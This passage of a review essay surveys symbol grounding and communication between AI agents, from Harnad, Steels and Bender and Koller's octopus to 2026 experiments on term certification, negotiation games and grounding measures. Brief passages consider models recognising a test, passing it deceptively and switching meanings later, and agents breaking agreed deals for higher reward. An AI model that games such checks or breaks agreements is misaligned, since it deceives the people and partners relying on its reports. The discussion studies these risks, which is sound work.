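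Meanings can also change after certification. In a simulation where one agent's use of a term shifted, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the tests removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%. A proposed method for recovering lost terms is for the agent with fewer definite judgements to adopt the other's usage, after which both take the test again.

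The procedure tests only single terms, so agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues think current models probably can't pass the test deliberately and switch meanings later, since they would have to recognise the test and keep up the deception. The Anthropic team's findings make it seem more likely that models could recognise a test, although the explanations behind those findings are open to Šekrst and Geld's objection.

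### Is agreement between models enough?

For some purposes, agents only need to agree with each other on how to use a word. Two programs that exchange stock levels need to use "low" in the same way, but it matters little whether a customer would too. Certification fits such cases well because it tests how the programs use words on actual events instead of relying on familiar words.

Task success is not a sufficient test when people have to rely on the agents' words. Two agents that both call a threatening message "benign" would pass together, and copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Pairs of GPT-5 models also did far better on tangrams than person-model pairs. One reason to expect such a difference, according to Jones and colleagues, is that people economise on effort when they communicate and models are not limited in the same way.

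Testing whether agents use terms as people do requires including people in the test. Schoenegger and colleagues' procedure allows this because it doesn't require both parties to be models. A human moderator could judge the same posts as an agent, and a term would pass only if the agent applied it as the moderator did. The researchers have not tried this. At the 5% threshold, the moderator would have to make at least 52 definite judgements per term, and at least 52 more whenever the model changed.

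## What would it take for a message to be grounded?

A language model that passed Schoenegger and colleagues' test would apply "spam" to the same posts as a moderator. Some philosophers would consider that a good reason to say the model means something by the word, while others would say it had only learned to copy a human habit. This dispute began before language models, with programs that followed rules people had written.

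### Tying symbols to the senses

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "pick up a big red block" in a simulated world. It could do this because Winograd had written rules linking each word to features of that world. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in such a program could have meaning for the program itself, and not just for the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A learner with no other source of information would look up each unknown string of characters and find only more unknown strings, never learning what any of them stands for.

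Harnad's solution starts with the senses. An iconic representation copies the pattern that an object projects onto a sense organ. A categorical representation keeps only the features that members of a category share, so the system can tell a horse from other things. The system can then attach the name "horse" to the category and build new meanings from names it already understands, such as "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbol system to combine their names.

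The way children learn words makes this plausible. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. They suggest wavelengths or colour codes, but children learn the word by seeing things that people call red.

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that a sensory representation is still a representation. Linking the word "horse" to a stored image connects one internal state to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. They imagine a neural network trained to predict what comes next in millions of recordings, each made by an implant that captures everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. The network's words would be tied to sights and sounds as closely as possible, but like a language model, it would have only records of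 other people's interactions with the world.

A defender of Harnad could reply that a camera image differs from a dictionary entry because the object in front of the camera causes it. Mollo and Millière agree that causes matter but think they are not enough. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but smoke doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken about it. On their view, a state is about something if it carries information about it and acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. They call this referential grounding. For example, evolution preserved certain neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it has made an error.

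### Success in a language game

Luc Steels argued in 2008 that enough progress had been made to say "that the symbol grounding problem has been solved". His robots had bodies, cameras and motors, and acted without human intervention once an experiment began. They built networks linking objects, concepts and symbols, and used the symbols to communicate about their surroundings. Steels thought that once a robot could use a word to direct another robot's attention to an object, there was nothing further to explain.

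In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) asks for whom the communication in Steels's experiments is a success. He argues that a symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, which requires a goal. The programmers defined communicative success and chose settings that would lead to it, so the goal was theirs. On his view, the robots model part of what language does, but modelling this does not give their symbols meaning.

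Müller applies the same reasoning to a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which a simple machine with no built-in goal gets the meaning of its symbols from the internal states that accompany its actions. Müller sees no difference between a machine without a goal and a sunflower turning towards the sun. If the machine does have a goal, someone must have supplied it, which Floridi's conditions rule out.

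One answer is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and nobody concludes that their words for food are meaningless. Mollo and Millière make this precise by arguing that learning, like evolution, can give a state a function. The disagreement is then over whether reward designed by a researcher counts as the right kind of learning.

Müller's position is also milder than his milk comparison suggests. He distinguishes the hard problem of how meaning arises at all, which involves conscious experience, from the easy problem of how to reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine. He thinks only the easy problem is urgent, and he lists Steels's robots among the answers to it.

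Agents can use messages successfully without grounding them, no matter whose goal the messages serve. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents won 95% of their games on random numbers, which correspond to nothing in the world that a message could name. Steels's requirement that robots act among physical objects rules out games played on noise, but it still allows some shortcuts. For example, two robots could refer to "the brighter one" whenever two objects are present.

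### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the question for language models in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve with those expressions. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. The octopus has never seen a coconut or had any access to what the islanders want. Bender and Koller argue that it learns form without meaning, and that it would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult.

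The prediction that the octopus would fail now looks doubtful. Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The thought experiment still supports the intuition that the octopus means nothing by "coconut", but it no longer provides a test that would show this.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, dispute the inference that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They hypothesize that networks trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrive at representations with a common structure. If so, patterns among words could reveal what the words refer to. For example, if the octopus knows how similar three words in the islanders' messages are to each other, and how similar three unlabelled pictures are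 to each other, it might be able to match the words to the pictures by comparing the two sets of similarities.

| Pair of words | Similarity | Pair of pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "wolf" | 0.8 | A and C | 0.7 |
| "dog" and "boat" | 0.3 | A and B | 0.4 |
| "wolf" and "boat" | 0.1 | B and C | 0.2 |

There are six ways to match the words with the pictures, but only one ranks the pairs of words and the pairs of pictures in the same order of similarity. "Dog" is in the two most similar pairs of words, and A is in the two most similar pairs of pictures, so A is the dog, C the wolf and B the boat. In a referential game, all six codes for a cup, a key and a shoe win equally often, because the symbols have no similarities to compare. The method also fails if two of the words are interchangeable. If "dog" and "wolf" had been equally similar to "boat", the octopus could not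 have told which was which.

Real representations are similar enough for this to work some of the time. Ramidi and Scharp cite Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision and language networks without any labelled pairs and sorted photographs into ten classes with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In another study they cite, a simulated learner matched two new words with two new images correctly about 80% of the time once it knew 21 concepts, and about 90% once it knew 83.

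Ramidi and Scharp sketch an explanation of meaning. People write certain words together because they experience certain things together, so the patterns in text have causes in the world. On this account, a language model's words would mean something if they had the right patterns, caused in the right way. Ramidi and Scharp reject the stronger Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on the basic structure of reality. English "dragon" and Portuguese "dragão" have similar places in their languages, but there are no dragons for the shared structure to represent.

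Ramidi and Scharp concede that the methods for making representations may produce some of the similarity between them. In the study of the simulated learner, the same type of algorithm produced the representations of both words and images. In Ramidi and Scharp's version of the story, the octopus also learns what "coconut" refers to after getting a camera, so it no longer learns from text alone. Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still say that knowing what a word refers to is different from knowing what a speaker is trying to do with it. The octopus might identify coconuts correctly without knowing that the islander is asking for help.

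### Establishing that a partner has understood

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe grounding as something people do together in conversation. In 1991 they wrote that "the participants try to establish that what has been said has been understood". A speaker offers a description, the partner accepts it or asks for clarification, and the two add it to their common ground, the information they both take to be shared. This is how Brennan's speakers settled on "a fish with different colors". In this sense, even an accurate message is not grounded until someone acknowledges it.

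Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether pairs of language models can do this. Two models shared a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each had private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They exchanged up to five messages each, then bought resources without seeing each other's purchases. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned points. Each game had four rounds.

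The researchers ran 720 games using three models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) in every combination. They included only situations in which each model, working alone with all the information, had found the best joint plan on a single attempt, so any failure was unlikely to come from the arithmetic.

When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs of the same model earned 63% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18% without. But pairs still asked for too much in 15.7% of all rounds. A language model that labelled the conversations found a broken agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, its partner agreed, and the agent then worked out its purchase as if it had never made the proposal.

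To find out how much came from hidden information, Yao and colleagues let the agents in one pairing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen, see both of their projects before they talked.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair asked for too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
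| Poor but workable plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

When the agents knew each other's projects, they wasted less but broke agreements about as often. They also became twice as likely to keep a mediocre plan. This fits Clark and Brennan's idea that understanding takes work beyond having the facts.

However, the models did recover from obvious failures. After a round in which they had asked for too much, they earned points in the next round 83.3% of the time, and 81.7% of games included at least one round with the best joint outcome. But they often kept a plan that worked when it could have been better.

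A broken agreement also doesn't necessarily mean an agent misunderstood, because it may understand a deal and break it for a higher reward. Yao and colleagues leave separating the two cases to future work. The labels are also rough because the labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators. The researchers tested no flagship models, and they tested no pairs of people, so the study doesn't show how much better people would have done.

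Mollo and Millière have a more general objection to common ground as an account of meaning. Partners can share an understanding only if their own representations are already about something. Two agents could confirm every message and still be coordinating on a private quirk of their inputs. Mollo and Millière do grant that common ground does something reference can't. Two speakers may tie the same word to different things, and they can find out only by checking with each other, which Kondylidis and colleagues' agents, with their two meanings of "ba", never did.

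### Grounding by inheritance

Mollo and Millière identify five things that researchers call grounding: tying words to objects, to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, or to a database of facts. They argue that all but the first tie one representation to another, so only the first connects words to the world. On Harnad's question, they argue that some language models make this connection without cameras or bodies.

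Two arguments suggest that language models trained on text may be grounded. The first is structural. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could turn colour words it had not been shown into roughly correct numerical colour codes, so it had learned something from text alone about how colours relate to each other. The second is causal and historical. Language models learn from text that people produced while dealing with the world, and developers train many of them further on human ratings of their answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this gives certain models the kind of connection to the world that their account requires. On one interpretation, the ratings can reward true answers, which could give the model's internal states the function of tracking facts as well as likely wording.

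*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière had already declined to take a position on whether language models understand anything. They regard grounded internal states as a possible step towards understanding, though probably not sufficient for it.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that language models may contain states that track features of the world, but deny that the models ground anything. On their view, people connected words to things, and the models rely on those connections. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France. They therefore hold that the models bypass the grounding problem without solving it.

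Floridi and colleagues support this with a diagram of two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults and interprets texts, and also has direct experience. The model's route goes through tokens, training and output, and a human reader interprets the result. The diagram states their position clearly but can't establish it, because they decided which routes include experience when they drew it.

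A critic could point out that most people who know about Paris have never been there and, like a model, rely on what others have written. Floridi and colleagues accept that testimony can connect a person to Paris, but they say a person also has perception and a body, and takes responsibility for claims when asked for reasons. A model can't be held to account for saying something false. These differences are real, but they concern the kind of agent speaking more than what the word "Paris" refers to.

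Floridi and colleagues' treatment of error is harder to defend. They count an airline chatbot's invented refund policy as a hallucination because nobody could have drawn it from the airline's documents. In their view, the answer was a claim about refunds only because the customer read it as one. Mollo and Millière treat the possibility of error as a mark of representation, so for them the important question is whether training gave the chatbot's internal states the function of tracking the policy.

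### Two attempts to measure grounding

Two experiments from 2026 test parts of this dispute with measurements. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. "Book" in a note and "book" in speech therefore started out as different to the model as "book" and "toy", and it had to learn any connection between them.

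The test gives the model a scene followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "asked for a new book" and then "I love this". The researchers compare the probability of the spoken word "book" after that scene with its probability when the scene mentions something else, such as a toy. Their measure for a word $v$ is

$$G(v)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(v_{\text{spoken}}\mid \text{scene with } v)}{P(v_{\text{spoken}}\mid \text{scene with another object})}\right]$$

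If a book in the scene raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.2, the gain would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Across 100 common nouns, the gain grew throughout training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed almost no gain. Early in training, how often the two forms of a word appeared near each other in the training text explained part of the gain, but it explained less and less later.

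Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. In a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the scene to the place where the model predicts the next word. Switching these heads off raised surprisal, which is higher when the model finds the correct word less likely, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. A version with photographs instead of written scenes gave a similar but smaller effect.

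This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model's output depends on what is in the scene. The written version is limited because both forms of "book" are text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols with each other. Floridi and colleagues extend the criticism to the photographs, arguing that pixels are also a representation made by people, so the model has linked two kinds of human-made content.

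If any processing of a signal rules out contact with the world, that reply also rules it out for people, because the human eye converts light into nerve signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience and cameras don't. The disagreement is then about conscious experience, which is Müller's hard problem, and measuring attention heads will not settle it.

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) counts a label as grounded if a learner can use it to name new images and find matching ones, if the learner rejects images that no label fits, and if performance collapses when the researcher breaks the link between labels and images. The labels were nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". A pretrained vision network turned each photograph into a list of numbers. For each word, the main learner averaged the lists from five example photographs. It then gave each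 new photograph the word with the closest average.

In one experiment, a word could cover one category, such as frogs, or two categories together. The learner chose among three words, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

| What the word covered | Naming accuracy |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two categories that look similar to the network | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
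| Two very different categories | 53% |

Vera describes the last result as approaching chance, but 53% is well above the chance level of 33%. A second experiment separated similarity in appearance from similarity in meaning, which was taken from a dictionary-like database of word relations. Pairs of categories that looked alike were easy to learn whether or not they were related in meaning (88% in both cases). Pairs that looked different were harder, at 82%, even when they were related. The words became attached to regions of the vision network's representation, and human categories helped only where they coincided with those regions.

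The other tests gave mixed results. When random numbers replaced the representations of the images, naming accuracy fell to 30%. A learner set to reject every unfamiliar image also rejected 30% of the familiar ones. In the retrieval test, where the wrong images were chosen to look similar, the averaging learner found a correct image for a single-category word 47% of the time. In another test, several learners with different examples each chose a word for new images without communicating. When at least 70% of them chose the same word, it was correct 98% of the time, which Vera attributes mainly to their shared vision network. Feedback between the learners raised this to 100%.

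A critic could deny that anything in this experiment means something by "slithy". The learner compares averages, has no purpose and never uses the word to tell anyone anything. Vera claims only that the definition is a first measurable layer of grounding. Its advantage is that a label can fail the tests, and the failures indicate what the label is tied to. Someone who thinks meaning requires intent or experience will think the tests measure something else.

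### A robot that reports its camera features

One example makes the differences between these positions clearer. Suppose a robot like Lin and colleagues' autoencoder agents faces a red door. It compresses its camera features into a short message, and its own decoder can rebuild those features almost perfectly. It learned this from its own camera and has never seen human text.

| What grounding requires | Is the message grounded? | Reason |
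|---|---|---|
| A link to the senses (Harnad) | Partly | The message comes from the camera, but nothing requires it to sort things into categories such as "door" |
| Successful use (Steels) | Not yet | Rebuilding its own features involves no partner |
| Communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | No | The robot sends whatever it sees, whether or not it would help anyone |
| Common ground (Clark and Brennan) | No | Nobody has confirmed understanding the message |
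| Information plus a learned function (Mollo and Millière) | Yes, in the camera features; doubtful for the door | Training selected the message for preserving features |
| Matching structure (Ramidi and Scharp) | It depends on the code | Similar views must get similar messages |
| The agent's own experience (Floridi and colleagues) | No | Camera data are still representations |

Good reconstruction alone isn't enough for grounding under the structural account. If the code were scrambled and the decoder changed to match, reconstruction would be just as good, but messages about similar views would no longer resemble each other, so an outsider couldn't use their similarities to work out what they refer to.

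Floridi and colleagues would reach the same verdict about the robot as about a language model, but only half of their argument applies. The robot did not inherit its code from human writers, so the objection that it depends on their work does not apply. That leaves only the claim that a camera gives it no experience. They also write that a partial solution would involve a system developing its own causal connections to the world, for example through sensors in a limited domain. This robot comes close to that description, though they deny that current robots qualify.

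Suppose sunlight falls on a red poster so that the camera produces exactly the features it produces for a red door. The robot sends the message it sends for a red door, and its decoder rebuilds the features perfectly. On the information-and-function account, the message is wrong if its function is to report doors, but correct if its function is to report the features. The reconstruction loss is low either way, so training on it alone can never correct the mistake, and on Mollo and Millière's account there would be no mistake about a door.

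Lin and colleagues' actual agents are a less clear case, because reward for opening doors helped shape the features that their messages had to preserve. The claim that the messages are about doors would be stronger if the agents also learned from reward which messages to send, but they mostly did worse when Lin and colleagues tried this.

A partner could supply what is missing. If a second robot went to the poster, found no door and reported this, and the first robot then changed how it described such views, the message would have a use and could be wrong, and the robots would have the beginnings of common ground. A person might still not understand it. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents understood each other through "Mike has a hat", but human listeners could only guess. To understand the robot's messages, a person would need to know which views produce them, and would have to check this again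 whenever the two robots corrected each other.
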